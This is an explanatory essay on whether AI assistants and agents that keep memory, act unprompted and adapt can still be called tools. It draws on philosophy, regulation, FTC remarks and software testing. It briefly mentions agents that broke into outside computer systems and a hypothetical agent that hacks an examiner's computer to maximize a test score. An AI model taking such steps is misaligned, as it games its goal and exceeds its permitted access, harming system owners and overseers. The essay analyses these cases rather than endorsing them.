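# Whether AI systems are still tools once they persist, act on their own and adapt

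## What it means to call AI a tool

Calling an AI system a tool describes it as an instrument that people use for their own purposes. People have talked about computers this way since at least the 1950s, and the description fits a pocket calculator almost perfectly. A calculator does nothing until someone uses it, and it gives the same answer to the same problem every time, no matter who is using it.

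An AI assistant that has handled one person's email for six months might start work at seven each morning without anyone prompting it. It might also have built up notes on whose messages matter, which meetings its user tends to refuse and how formal to be with the accountant, so a message that arrives in June gets a different reply from the one it would have got in January. If the assistant turns down an invitation the user wanted to accept, someone may have to trace the refusal to a particular note, and that note to the exchange that produced it.

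People disagree about whether the assistant is still a tool. Part of the trouble is that the word bundles several claims together:

1. The thing is inert until someone uses it.
2. It behaves the same way in each use.
3. Its purpose comes from the user.
4. Its effects trace back to somebody's act.
5. For that reason, a person answers for those effects.

The calculator satisfies all five claims, which makes them easy to mistake for a single claim. Everyday examples show that some can hold without the others. A thermostat turns on the boiler while the household sleeps, yet the household clearly still owes the gas bill. Leather boots change shape with wear. A parking meter serves the council's purpose far more than the driver's. When a toddler releases the handbrake of a parked car, the toddler's act causes the damage, but the toddler is not responsible for it. And a dog's owner may have to pay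 for a bite that nothing the owner did caused. (Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when it seems that someone should answer for a harm but nobody meets the usual conditions for blame.) The email assistant plainly fails the first claim and, because of its notes, probably the second, but that alone does not show whether it satisfies the other three.

Definitions of "tool" also leave the question open. In *Is AI a tool or are you?*, the philosopher who writes as Hilarius Bookbinder found almost no philosophical work on the concept and proposed one necessary condition, that a tool increases a person's agency while the act stays recognizably that person's own. Someone who uses a rake, for example, is still the one raking the leaves. The essay also quotes Aristotle, who used the term more broadly and counted a helmsman's look-out man as a living tool, alongside the rudder as a lifeless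 one.

In *Just a metatool?*, Jon Dron, who studies learning and technology at Athabasca University, gives a stricter account. He says a tool has five attributes: it is an object, it has a purpose, it extends what some actor can do, the actor performs an organized action with it, and doing so changes something other than the tool itself. The organized action matters most. Dron classes a dishwasher as an appliance, rather than a tool like a dish sponge, because its maker has already organized the washing. He counts prompts as tools but not the generative AI systems that receive them, just as a shepherd's commands are tools but the sheepdog is not. He prefers to call these systems "metatools", meaning things that themselves use tools to do people's bidding.

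This list only partly overlaps with the five claims. It doesn't address whether a tool stays the same over time or who answers for the results. A dishwasher fails Dron's test, but people don't blame it for a broken plate. Dron also holds that generative AI systems act on their users' intentions and have none of their own, which is consistent with the third claim. The practical worry is that the word "tool" leads people to overestimate their control and expect more predictable results than they will get. Others use the word more broadly. A law article, *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), defines an "autonomous tool" as a device of human origin that does something useful without oversight, which would include a dishwasher.

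### Describing, blaming and prescribing

Speakers also use the tool metaphor for different purposes, sometimes to describe AI and sometimes to recommend a way of talking about it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, did both on one day in May 2023. He told a US Senate subcommittee that the company's GPT-4 model was "a tool, not a creature", and one that people control to a great degree, as GeekWire reported. Evidence could show that description to be wrong. Afterwards, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman speaks after congressional hearing on AI*, he gave reporters advice about how to talk, saying it was very important to "keep talking about this as a tool" because the temptation to see a person in the machine is so strong.

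In a related use, "tool" describes what AI ought to be. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman wants designers to build AI as a powerful tool, not a teammate, so that trained users stay in control. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) points out that an organization that treats AI this way is assuming that every function the AI offers is reliable. Holden Karnofsky's "tool AI", a system that advises people and leaves the acting to them, is a proposal of the same kind. These are design goals, so an agent that misbehaves is, if anything, a reason to have them rather than a counterexample.

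Calling AI a tool is also a way of assigning responsibility. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition system on as many as three billion images. When regulators objected that the system violated privacy, Clearview replied that its algorithm was neutral because it was separate from the database of faces. Whatever its technical merits, this reply was an argument about who was to blame. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case and notes that the company kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, mainly because privacy laws differ.

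Few people separate these uses, but Narayanan and Kapoor do. They begin *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by stating that their phrase "normal technology" is a description, a prediction and a prescription.

### The parts of an AI system

Clearview's reply depended on where one part of a system ends and the next begins, and so do most arguments about whether AI stays the same between uses. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between "AI model" and "AI system" blurred throughout. They propose that a model is a trained network, made up of its architecture and its weights, the numbers set during training (175 billion of them in OpenAI's GPT-3). A system is one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and whatever connects the parts. Standing instructions to the model, and any database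 it draws on, belong to the system. The distinction has already mattered in a Chinese court, which convicted the developers of a chatbot application, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. The judges blamed the application rather than the underlying model because components of the application had led the model to produce the material.

In a typical deployment, the model's weights stay fixed, and processing text does not change them. An email assistant that remembers anything between sessions therefore needs a memory store, such as files or a database outside the weights, and a harness, the ordinary software around the model. Anthropic defines the harness as the system that enables a model to act as an agent by processing inputs, managing the model's calls to other software and returning results. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves "harness"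 for the loop that calls the model and uses "scaffolding" for the instructions. Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms, which is easier.

At seven in the morning, a timer in the harness goes off. The harness fetches the new messages, adds the standing instructions and the relevant notes from the memory store, and passes all of it to the model as one long text. The model returns more text, which might be a request to open the calendar. If so, the harness checks that the user has permitted this, opens the calendar, adds what it finds to the text and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model's output indicates that the work is finished, and the harness saves any new notes. A model in a harness that lets it plan and act over many steps is called an AI agent, a term that doesn't imply a mind or moral standing.

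### Persistence, autonomy and adaptation

A system's state is whatever it carries forward from earlier use that affects what it does next. Persistence means keeping state across tasks and sessions. Autonomy means choosing and carrying out steps without a person approving each one. Adaptation means a lasting change in behaviour after release. The email assistant has all three. People discussing AI agents often treat them as one property, but a system can have any one without the others.

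A system can persist, act autonomously or adapt without doing the other two. A translation system that works through a long novel for a week, saving its place each night and waiting for an editor to approve every paragraph, persists but has no autonomy. It also doesn't adapt, because it translates the next book just as it would have before. A coding agent that receives a bug report and works for an hour in a fresh copy of the software, choosing its own steps, has autonomy but neither persists nor adapts, because it loses everything when the harness deletes the copy. A chatbot without memory adapts if its maker replaces its weights overnight with new ones trained on newly licensed books. Its behavior changes, though it has kept nothing from anyone's earlier use.

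Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of catastrophic risk, distinguish the autonomy people grant a system from how reliably it works. A system may have broad permissions and still do badly on long tasks. They add that adaptation does not imply agency, since a model can adjust its answers without any means of acting on the world.

The word "adaptation" covers changes that happen in different places. Within a conversation, a model can pick up a new task from a few examples, which is called in-context learning. In *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, a survey of the move from chatbots to agents, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) credit GPT-3 with showing that this requires no change to the weights. The effect ends with the conversation, so it does not count as lasting adaptation. Sienicki and Sienicki compare this sort of responsiveness to a thermostat,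 which reacts to every change of temperature under a rule that may never change.

If the harness saves a note from that conversation and feeds it back the next day, the change lasts even though the weights stay the same. Two people who start with identical assistants can end the year with systems that treat the same message differently, and either of them can read the notes and delete one. Revised standing instructions work in much the same way. New weights, however, can change behaviour for everyone who uses the model, and nobody can read them the way they read notes. Zhang and colleagues write that knowledge in the weights is hard to audit or to update precisely.

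The second of the five claims, that it "behaves the same way in each use", may therefore be true of the model but not of the system. A snapshot test will not reveal this difference because it examines the system in only one state, usually as released and with an empty memory store.

### From Licklider to the agents of 2026

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist and computing pioneer, was already dissatisfied with the tool metaphor in 1960. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) used another writer's phrase, "mechanically extended man", for earlier machines, whose human operators supplied the initiative, the direction, the integration and the criterion while the mechanical parts merely extended an arm or an eye. Licklider hoped for a partnership, like that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers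 did the routine work in between. Licklider kept a record of working hours in 1957 and found that this kind of preparatory work, such as finding data, converting units and plotting graphs, took up about 85 per cent of "thinking" time.

Two remarks in the paper are still relevant. Licklider wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", which limits the third claim to a period. He also observed that people told a computer exactly which steps to take, and the whole process stopped if something unforeseen came up, whereas they told one another what to achieve without specifying the steps. Licklider thought computers would in time devise their own procedures for reaching stated goals, though researchers had so far shown this only in principle. An email assistant can now act on an instruction such as "keep my mornings free", which gives a goal but not the steps for reaching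 it.

In the Soviet Union, the tool metaphor was close to official doctrine. Matthijs Maas recounts this history in *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's 2023 review of metaphors for AI. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigners attacked cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, as a bourgeois pseudoscience, and Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the comparison of man and machine. Soviet scientists came to regard computers as "tools to think with" and never as "thinking machines". The Academy of Sciences did not recognize the label "AI" until 1987, four years after the US military's research agency began a billion-dollar programme to build machines that think.

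The chatbots of 2023 fitted the tool metaphor fairly well. Zhang and colleagues describe the typical system of that stage as stateless, meaning that it answered a question in one pass through the network and had no persistent memory. The public was less sure that AI was a tool. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked about 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like…". Tools such as calculators and Swiss Army knives made up 10 per cent of the answers, level with "brain" and just ahead of "search engine". Over the period, "assistant", "teacher" and "friend" became more common, "computer" and "search engine" became less common, and the share of answers that likened AI to a person rose by 34 per cent. Most of this happened before persistent agents were widely used, so the change in language is poor evidence that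 the machines had changed. People may have been responding to fluent conversation.

AI systems have since changed. Zhang and colleagues describe a shift from agents that call on other software for a single task to systems, such as the agent platform OpenClaw, that keep a permanent workspace of files, logs, permissions and reusable procedures. People also began to describe AI differently. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI runs on, said in an October 2025 keynote that "AI is not a tool. AI is work," according to Investing.com's summary, *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025). The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who does not sell AI hardware, made a similar claim at Davos in January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*.

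### Why policy makers care about the word

Maas counts 55 analogies for AI in expert, political and public debate, and argues that they shape policy at five stages: what engineers build, what scholars study, which problems reach the agenda, how officials frame them, and how legislatures and courts respond. International lawyers, for example, have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals in war, and each comparison leads to a different view of whether the weapons are lawful. In the United States, if a court likens a chatbot to a search engine, the chatbot's maker might get some of the legal protection online services have for material other people supply. If the court instead regards the chatbot as a creator of content, the maker is legally responsible for what it produces.

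The Institute for Law & AI review lists "tool" among the terms for how people relate to AI. The term leads officials to focus on reliability and engineering rather than on whether AI might be a subject. The review places "agent" and "autonomous system" in a separate group of terms for how AI works, which draw attention to incentives, human control and gaps in accountability. This grouping suggests that a system could work as an agent and still be a tool in its relation to people, a possibility that the usual debate over tool or agent leaves out.

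It is less certain how much metaphors sway people. Most of Maas's evidence is case histories, in which the metaphor is only one influence among many. Maas also cites a 2011 experiment in which some participants read about crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". The virus group leaned more towards public-health remedies, but most of that group still preferred law and order. Maas therefore asks which features of a technology each metaphor hides, rather than looking for the correct one.

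The greater danger may come when a metaphor becomes a legal definition. In the 1990s, American export controls set a threshold for "high-performance computers" that, in Maas's judgement, treated the technology as far too static. A safety rule that took the second claim for granted and tested an assistant only at release would run the same risk if the assistant added to its own notes every day.

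## The case that AI is still a tool

People who defend the tool metaphor can accept almost everything about the email assistant that starts work at seven and keeps its own notes. Some argue that acting takes intention and reflection, which machines lack. Others point out that the assistant's notes never change the model inside it. A third group focuses less on how the system works than on responsibility, which they say must rest with the people who make, own and run it. These arguments are independent, so one can fail without weakening the others.

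### Agency as intention and reflection

Margaryan (2025), a professor at Copenhagen Business School, argues in *AI is not an agent* that Harari misunderstood agency when he told *The Daily Show* that AI is an agent because it can make decisions and invent new ideas by itself. In Margaryan's account, an agent acts with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness (adjusting its conduct as it goes) and self-reflexivity (examining its thoughts and motives), which machines currently can't do. Margaryan also objects to calling AI a collaborator, because collaboration requires partners of similar status who can form intentions and bear responsibility. On this view, a machine that can do neither is something people use to pursue their own goals.

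In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025), a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, sets a longer test. An agent needs an intention of its own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. Rehak says that AI systems receive their intentions from outside and behave deterministically. ChatGPT gives varying answers to the same question only because its developers deliberately built in random parameters, so this variation too comes from a human decision. When a system fails to serve its purpose, its maker or operator modifies it, as people do with tools.

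Some of these conditions are weaker than others. Determinism separates machines from people only if human decisions are not determined, which many philosophers doubt. The email assistant works from a text containing the calendar, the new messages and last month's notes, so it is hard to see why it has no internal representation of its situation, unless "representation" already means something that only a mind can have. The argument therefore depends mostly on intention and conscious decision.

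Ober and Tasioulas (2024) argue in *AI Ethics with Aristotle* that AI systems lack the capacity to reflect on whether a goal is ethically worth pursuing. They grant that the systems are autonomous in a minimal sense, since they run without human guidance beyond a certain point and produce results that their designers don't fully control or predict. But people choose the ends and decide which means are acceptable before they use an "intelligent tool". The paper, written in the time of GPT-4, also cites the models' lack of common sense. That evidence is now dated, but the argument about goals doesn't depend on it, because a system can prove a hard theorem without considering whether the theorem was worth proving.

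A critic might answer that AI assistants refuse some requests and give ethical reasons for refusing. Ober and Tasioulas would call this simulation. They expect machines to become able to imitate a virtuous person's actions convincingly, without the settled disposition to act for the right reasons. They may be correct, but their view implies that no behaviour could count against it.

Ober and Tasioulas do not rule out future machines that can deliberate about ends, and they say that nobody could morally use such a machine as a tool. They draw a warning from Aristotle, who defended slavery by supposing that some people could follow a master's plan through a complicated series of actions but could not deliberate about ends. Aristotle admitted that an observer could not tell these "natural slaves" from anyone else. Ober and Tasioulas think he believed in them anyway because his ideal community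 needed their labour. The same suspicion applies to the tool metaphor, since companies and their customers have much to gain from concluding that a very capable system is only an instrument.

Holtgrave, a philosopher at the University of Halle, gives the most accommodating version of this case in *An Agent or a Tool?*, a 2025 article in *Contemporary Aesthetics*. He links agency to intentionality, autonomy and responsibility, but concedes that someone could develop a less demanding notion of agency that fits AI. He asks what calling AI an agent would add when a human agent is already involved.

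Holtgrave's main example is a painter who buys a robot that paints to order. The robot can manage a single line but botches anything complicated. Over time the painter learns to give longer, more exact commands and to predict their results, until using the robot is much like using a brush. A visitor who watches the robot thinks the picture has two makers, or that the robot did most of it. The painter knows this is wrong and takes the blame if the picture is bad. Holtgrave concludes that the visitor sees a second agent only because the visitor lacks practical knowledge. Similarly, if someone burns their hair trying to dry it with a toaster, talking about what the toaster wanted does not explain much.

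Holtgrave answers two objections. The painter need not understand how the robot works inside, because photographers master their cameras without knowing all the physics. The results need not be predictable either, because a person who throws dice intends to leave the outcome to chance, and the dice do not become a second agent. Holtgrave also borrows from Martin Heidegger the idea that a thing is a tool because of its place among other things people use. Hammers are for driving nails, nails for joining boards, and boards for making walls. AI has a place of this kind when a doctor uses it to reach a diagnosis and uses the diagnosis to choose a treatment. On this view, how much goes on inside the machine does not determine whether it is a tool.

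The example depends on the painter being there to give commands, and on the robot staying the same while the painter gets to know it. An assistant that answers email overnight has nobody there to command it, and if it keeps revising its notes, its user's practical knowledge of it may go out of date. Holtgrave also admits that a labourer on a building site can be both an agent and a tool. He replies that the labourer is a full human agent, whereas AI is at most a weaker kind, but his conclusion then rests on the difference between people and machines rather than on Heidegger.

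Even if the argument from agency succeeds, it shows only that today's AI is not a person, or not an agent in the way that people are. A thing can lack forethought without being a tool, as a river does, and Dron's sheepdog, which probably has some forethought, is not a tool on his account either. Of the five claims implied by the word "tool", the argument supports the third, that the purpose comes from the user, and gives some support to the fifth, that a person is responsible for the effects. It has no bearing on whether a system waits until someone uses it or behaves the same way each time.

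This is why Harari and Margaryan largely talk past each other. Harari means that AI makes choices, and Margaryan means that it doesn't reflect on them, and both could be right. A software engineer who calls a model in a harness an agent can agree with both. But a lack of reflection isn't much comfort to anyone worried about control. Ober and Tasioulas themselves connect it with the fear of an AI that wipes out humanity to make more paper clips because it can't question that goal.

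### The fixed-weights argument

The engineering argument needs no theory of mind. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, examined how eleven regulatory and industry frameworks define agentic AI and found mistakes in all of them. One mistake concerns learning. The government of New South Wales, for example, describes AI agents as adapting continuously through learning, and the Bank of Singapore says that its own system keeps improving through memory. Osmond, a legal researcher in London, and Jego, an engineering researcher in Paris, object as follows:

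1. A standard agent uses a frozen model, whose weights do not change with use.
2. What people call its memory is the harness adding stored text to the model's input. The text may be records of earlier interactions, or documents that the software finds by searching a database, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.
3. The output reflects earlier use only because text from that earlier use is now part of the input. The model has not learned anything in the machine-learning sense of the word.
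4. Developers decide what data the software stores, what its searches bring up and what the standing instructions tell the model to do with the results.
5. A law that defines agents as things that learn therefore aims at the wrong target. It may require a new certificate or impact assessment whenever an agent seems to have evolved, when "the system has not changed at all", and it may miss the developers' decisions about storage and retrieval.

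Osmond and Jego make a similar point about access to data. Britain's data protection regulator worries that agents will get access to more personal data than they need. Osmond and Jego reply that an agent cannot widen its own purpose, and that if it reads the wrong files, a developer failed to restrict its access. They also note that the Bank of Singapore's supposedly proactive system, which writes reports on where clients' wealth came from, does nothing until a member of staff uploads some documents. This supports the claim that tools are inert until used, though "used" must be read very broadly to include being triggered by a timer that someone set six months ago.

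The first three steps fairly describe how most agents work. The fifth is mistaken, because the system can change even when the model has not. Suppose a clinic employs a doctor who forgets every patient overnight and reads the files each morning. If a nurse writes "allergic to penicillin" in a patient's file, the clinic stops giving that patient penicillin, even though the doctor has learned nothing. To know how the clinic treats people, you would have to look at the files as well as the doctor's training. In the same way, to know how the email assistant behaves, you would have to look at its notes as well as its model.

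The best evidence against Osmond and Jego's conclusion is in their own paper. Elsewhere in it, they argue that an agent's "agency" comes from the combination of the model, the surrounding software and the permissions. They say that a company fundamentally alters a system's agency if it takes a freely available model, puts it in a loop and connects it to a live database. The model's weights don't change in that case either. If new permissions can transform a system around a frozen model, new notes can presumably change it too, and how much they change it has to be measured. The definition of agentic AI that Osmond and Jego recommend to lawmakers even includes "adapting its behaviour based on human feedback".

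The fourth step also needs care. Developers may decide that an agent should keep notes on its user's preferences, but they don't usually write the notes. The model generates them and the harness saves them, often without anyone reading them first, so the developers have chosen the policy but not what the notes say. Fixed permissions limit what an agent can do, but they don't make its steps predictable. Osmond and Jego themselves criticize the EU's AI Act for relying on a system's "intended purpose", on the grounds that developers cannot foresee the steps an agent will take to reach its goal.

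The remaining argument is still useful advice for a regulator. When a system with fixed weights changes, the changes are in stored text, retrieval rules and permissions. People can inspect and correct these, and can explain the changes without supposing that the machine has acquired a will. This supports the tool metaphor's fourth claim, that effects trace back to somebody's act. It supports the second claim, that the thing behaves the same way in each use, only for the model taken alone. The argument covers only systems whose weights nobody updates, so it no longer holds when a company swaps in a new model.

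### Owners who answer for their machines

Joanna Bryson's version of the tool metaphor does not require such sameness. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) distinguishes two senses in which a metaphor for robots could be correct. It could accurately describe what people are building, or it could be an appropriate guide to what they should build and how they should sell it. By "slaves" she means "servants you own", and she counts digital assistants as robots. She is willing to call such an assistant "an agent, an actor", and says that an autonomous robot by definition has its own motivational structure and ways of making decisions. She still classes it as a tool because people chose its motivations and designed how it makes decisions.

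She argues that robots belong to people, who design, manufacture and operate them and determine their goals, either directly or by specifying how the robots acquire their intelligence. Robots would not exist without deliberate human decisions to make them, however many stages come in between. So responsibility should fall where it does with other tools, normally on the operator, or on the manufacturer if the product was defective. The same applies to a machine that learns, because someone decided that it should learn.

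Bryson also recommends continuously copying a robot's memories to another site, so that a replacement body can carry on where the last one stopped and nobody hesitates over whether to save a person or a robot from a fire. Her ideal tool could therefore be used for years and build up detailed knowledge of a household while remaining property. If that is right, evidence that AI systems persist and adapt does not undermine her position.

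Bryson worries about what happens when people forget who is in charge. At an unstaffed railway station, for example, the ticket machine may speak more languages than a rural clerk would, but when the train fails to stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologize or order a taxi to the airport. The railway has saved on wages and also lowered the standard of service for which it is answerable. Bryson fears the same in war, where a public that blamed a robot for a killing would be excusing the chain of command. She points out that nobody expects moral agency of a cash machine, and she sees no technical reason to expect it of a mobile gun.

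Ferguson, who chairs the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took a similar position on 25 September 2026. Asked about AI agents that had got into outside computer systems, he said he would keep resisting the "anthropomorphizing of these tools". According to CNA, he added that companies had sometimes described their systems as acting beyond human control, but later reviews of the audit trails showed the systems had been carrying out instructions. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) quotes him more fully. Ferguson allowed that "agentic AI" can be a useful name for a new kind of tool, but said that the man who wielded the hammer should suffer the consequences.

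Bryson and Ferguson reach the same result for different reasons. In Ferguson's hammer analogy, a person is responsible because they told the tool to do something and the tool did it. His argument therefore depends on the audit trails showing what he says they show, and the incidents could prove him wrong. Bryson holds the owner responsible for having made or run the machine at all, whether or not anyone instructed it. If an agent did something that nobody had told it to do, a human would still be responsible under her rule, but Ferguson's analogy would provide no basis for holding anyone responsible.

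The word "told" is also ambiguous. Ferguson mentioned a joke about a man who orders his computer to hack a website and is horrified when it does. That man named the act in his instruction. But people mostly give agents goals and let them choose the steps, as Licklider foresaw in 1960. A person who tells an agent to get the highest possible score on a test has not obviously told it to break into the examiner's computer, even if the log shows an unbroken path from the instruction to the break-in.

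The hammer comparison also doesn't settle who is using the tool. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, takes the speech as a warning to companies that hope to escape liability by describing their agents as if they were people. He also recalls that in 2024 Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented when the FTC penalized Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool that could produce fake consumer reviews. Ferguson objected to punishing a developer for what other people might do with a multipurpose tool, and the FTC later cancelled the order while he was chairman. The two positions can be reconciled, because Rytr's customers were the ones using the tool, whereas a company whose agents break into a website during its own tests is both the maker and the user. Many cases will fall in between, such as when a customer sets a harmless goal and the product reaches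 it by harmful means.

Much of this case is a rule about blame, as Bryson acknowledges. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, she writes that AI's place in society "requires normative, not descriptive reasoning", because societies build both their machines and their ethics. A discovery about how agents work cannot directly refute such a rule, nor is the rule evidence that agents work like hammers. The rule doesn't even require them to be tools, since employers often have to pay for harm their employees cause at work and nobody concludes that employees are instruments. Someone could accept everything Bryson says about responsibility and still drop the word "tool". The best reason to keep the word is her prediction that people who think of robots as persons will waste affection on them and fail to hold the robots' owners responsible.

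### Control as a matter of design

Bryson's rule would be unfair if owners couldn't control what they owned, but Narayanan and Kapoor say they can. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* describes AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and rejects the idea that AI is an agent in determining its future. Narayanan and Kapoor can call AI normal without playing down its importance, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, which they say both utopian and dystopian writers tend to do. They think people can keep control through ordinary choices about how to build and use the systems, without any technical breakthrough.

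*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the companion they published in September 2025, calls it strange that the release of GPT-5 changed readers' minds about where AI was heading, since one product launch is poor evidence either way. In June 2026 they still described AI in their newsletter as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". Their point about GPT-5 is reasonable, but a long run of launches would be better evidence. If no run of products could overturn their description of AI, it would have become a prescription for how to treat AI.

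*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, says that some of the policy conclusions it responds to may be correct, but objects to the step from "AI's effects arrive gradually" to "AI is continuous with earlier technologies". The objection is a good one, because the speed at which offices adopt email assistants depends on budgets, habits and regulation, and reveals little about how hard the assistants are to control. The reply also rejects as deeply wrong the claim that control needs no technical breakthroughs.

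Narayanan and Kapoor's later research bears on that last point. They helped write a paper on evaluating AI agents, which the Berkman Klein Center (2026) at Harvard announced in February. The paper proposes that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. An assistant that handles nine invitations in ten correctly may be accurate enough for most users, but they can plan around its mistakes only if it makes the same ones each time. By this account, developers still have to engineer into agents the reliability that a calculator already has, and until they succeed, the second of the five claims describes an aim.

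## The case for treating AI as a system with state

A single rule covers everything a calculator does:

output = f(input)

The letter f stands for the procedure that turns a sum into an answer. Anyone who knows the procedure and the sum can work out the answer, and yesterday's sums make no difference. A system with state needs two rules:

output = g(input, state)

new state = h(input, state, output)

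The output rule, g, produces a response from the input and whatever the system has kept from earlier uses. The update rule, h, determines what the system keeps for the next use. The engineering case against the tool metaphor starts from these two rules. Like the fixed-weights argument, it involves no claim about minds.

Suppose the email assistant works for the owner of a small firm. In March, during a dispute with a supplier called Northfield, the owner tells the assistant to decline Northfield's meetings until the lawyers settle the matter. The memory feature keeps notes short, so the harness saves "Decline Northfield meetings." The lawyers settle in May, by telephone. In June Northfield proposes a meeting to sign a new contract, and the assistant declines it. A new copy of the assistant, with the same model but without the note, would have accepted.

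Chance doesn't explain the difference. Developers build randomness into language models, so g gives a set of probabilities rather than one fixed response. A loaded die also gives varied results, but its bias is the same on every throw. A change of state changes the probabilities themselves, as if the die's bias had changed.

Osmond and Jego would count the note as part of the model's input, so f still describes the model. But Northfield supplied only the invitation, and the rest of the input came from three months of earlier use. A tester trying to cover the full input before release would have to guess at notes that nobody had written yet.

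A system with state is hard to test because each state depends on the one before, so today's output can depend on everything that has gone into the system since it started. Suppose an assistant receives one message a day, of only ten possible kinds. Ten tests would cover every kind if the assistant had no state, but with state there are 10³⁰ possible histories after 30 days. Most of them probably make no difference to what the assistant does, but a tester can't easily tell which ones do.

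### Prediction, explanation and repair

To predict how the assistant will treat an invitation, the owner needs to know which of its notes the harness will retrieve. Explaining a past decision is harder, because the memory store may have changed since. An engineer who replays the June invitation on a new copy of the assistant will see the copy accept it, and may conclude that nothing is wrong. To reproduce the refusal, the engineer needs the memory store as it was that morning.

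In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep state, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) describe a duty they call "temporal accountability". If an agent's state has serious consequences, developers should be able to establish what information the agent held when it acted, why it acted, and how to find and repair any state later found to be bad.

Repair also works differently. A better model might not help, since it would receive the same note. Someone has to telephone Northfield, correct the note and find everything the software derived from it, such as a weekly summary that repeats it. Ding and colleagues warn that deleting an item often removes it from the main store but leaves its content in summaries and search indexes.

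The opposite problem is a correction that never reaches the store. *Tuning the Stochastic Machine* (Andrikopoulos, 2026) describes a senior engineer who corrects an AI assistant. A month later, the same kind of mistake appears in a colleague's session because the correction disappeared with the conversation. Andrikopoulos, a systems engineer, recommends saving each lasting correction with its date, its reason and the incident that prompted it, so that people can later decide whether to retire it. He offers three cases from his own practice and doesn't measure how well this works, but a date and a reason would have made the Northfield note much easier to question.

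### A thousand clean tests

The numbers in this example are invented. A company runs its assistant on 1,000 independent test invitations, each time with an empty memory store, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent. The company can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. (A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of clean tests.)

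On that basis the company expects no more than about 30 failures in its customers' next 10,000 uses. But if six months of stored history raises the failure rate to 2 per cent, those uses will produce about 200 failures. The company calculated correctly, but its estimate applies only to an assistant with an empty memory.

More tests with empty memory wouldn't help. A million clean runs would reduce the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.0003 per cent, but customers would still see about 200 failures. Running 149 tests with the six-month memory would have had a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one failure. It is difficult, however, to know which memories to test.

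An average failure rate can also hide the problem. Suppose a tenth of the 10,000 uses involve a troublesome memory and fail at 2 per cent, while the rest fail at 0.1 per cent. There will be about 20 failures among the 1,000 affected uses and 9 among the other 9,000. The overall rate is 0.29 per cent, just within the company's bound, even though the affected customers see failures 20 times as often as everyone else.

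Only experiments can show how much stored history changes real failure rates. The history could lower them, since notes can record corrections as well as mistakes. The example shows only that a snapshot test can't measure this effect.

Medical researchers face a similar difficulty. *Beyond P-Values* (2026), a paper on AI in health care, notes that standard statistical inference assumes the treatment under study stays fixed, but some medical AI systems keep learning from new patients' data. Those systems may change their internal workings as well as their notes, so the problem extends beyond agents with frozen weights.

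Companies that retest an AI system only when they release a new version may miss changes in between. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of one deployed agent, found that its performance also changed outside the recorded releases. This doesn't prove that memory was responsible. The study also found that changes in who reviewed the agent's work had hidden a real improvement, so the measurements had shifted as well as the agent. Pacchiardi and colleagues, whom Andrikopoulos cites, conclude that evaluators should follow a system's behaviour over time instead of judging it once at release.

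### Buttons and bank accounts

Computer scientists met this problem long before language models. In late 1982 David Harel, of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, began spending Thursdays with engineers designing the electronics for the Lavi, a fighter aircraft. In *Statecharts in the Making*, Harel (2009) recalls asking them what happened when the pilot pressed a certain button. They found the answer on page 389 of one volume of the specification. When he asked whether it was still true if a missile had locked on to a ground target, they found a different answer on page 895 of another volume. They had to telephone the air force by the fifth or sixth question, and the air force couldn't answer the eighth or ninth.

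These engineers could give the exact algorithm for measuring the distance to a target, but they had no account of how the aircraft would respond to a simple event in each of its many states. Harel realized that a junior programmer might end up deciding this without noticing, while writing some remote part of the code.

Harel and Pnueli (1985), in *On the Development of Reactive Systems*, singled out "reactive" systems as a class whose behaviour is especially hard to describe. In their book on checking such systems, Manna and Pnueli define a reactive system as one that keeps up an ongoing interaction with its environment, as an operating system does, instead of computing a final value and stopping. Pnueli (2007), in *Specifying Biological Systems as Reactive Systems*, illustrates the simpler kind of program, which does compute a final value, with one that adds up the first x odd numbers. It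 needs only the specification y = x², with no description of its internal steps. For a reactive system, Pnueli (1990) says, engineers need to specify the sequences of states or events it generates as it runs.

Harel responded by drawing diagrams of the aircraft's states, with arrows showing which events led from one to another. An air force pilot who had never seen such a diagram studied one on the blackboard for a couple of minutes and correctly pointed out that an arrow was in the wrong place. State makes a system harder to describe, but people can still understand and check it if someone has set out the rules.

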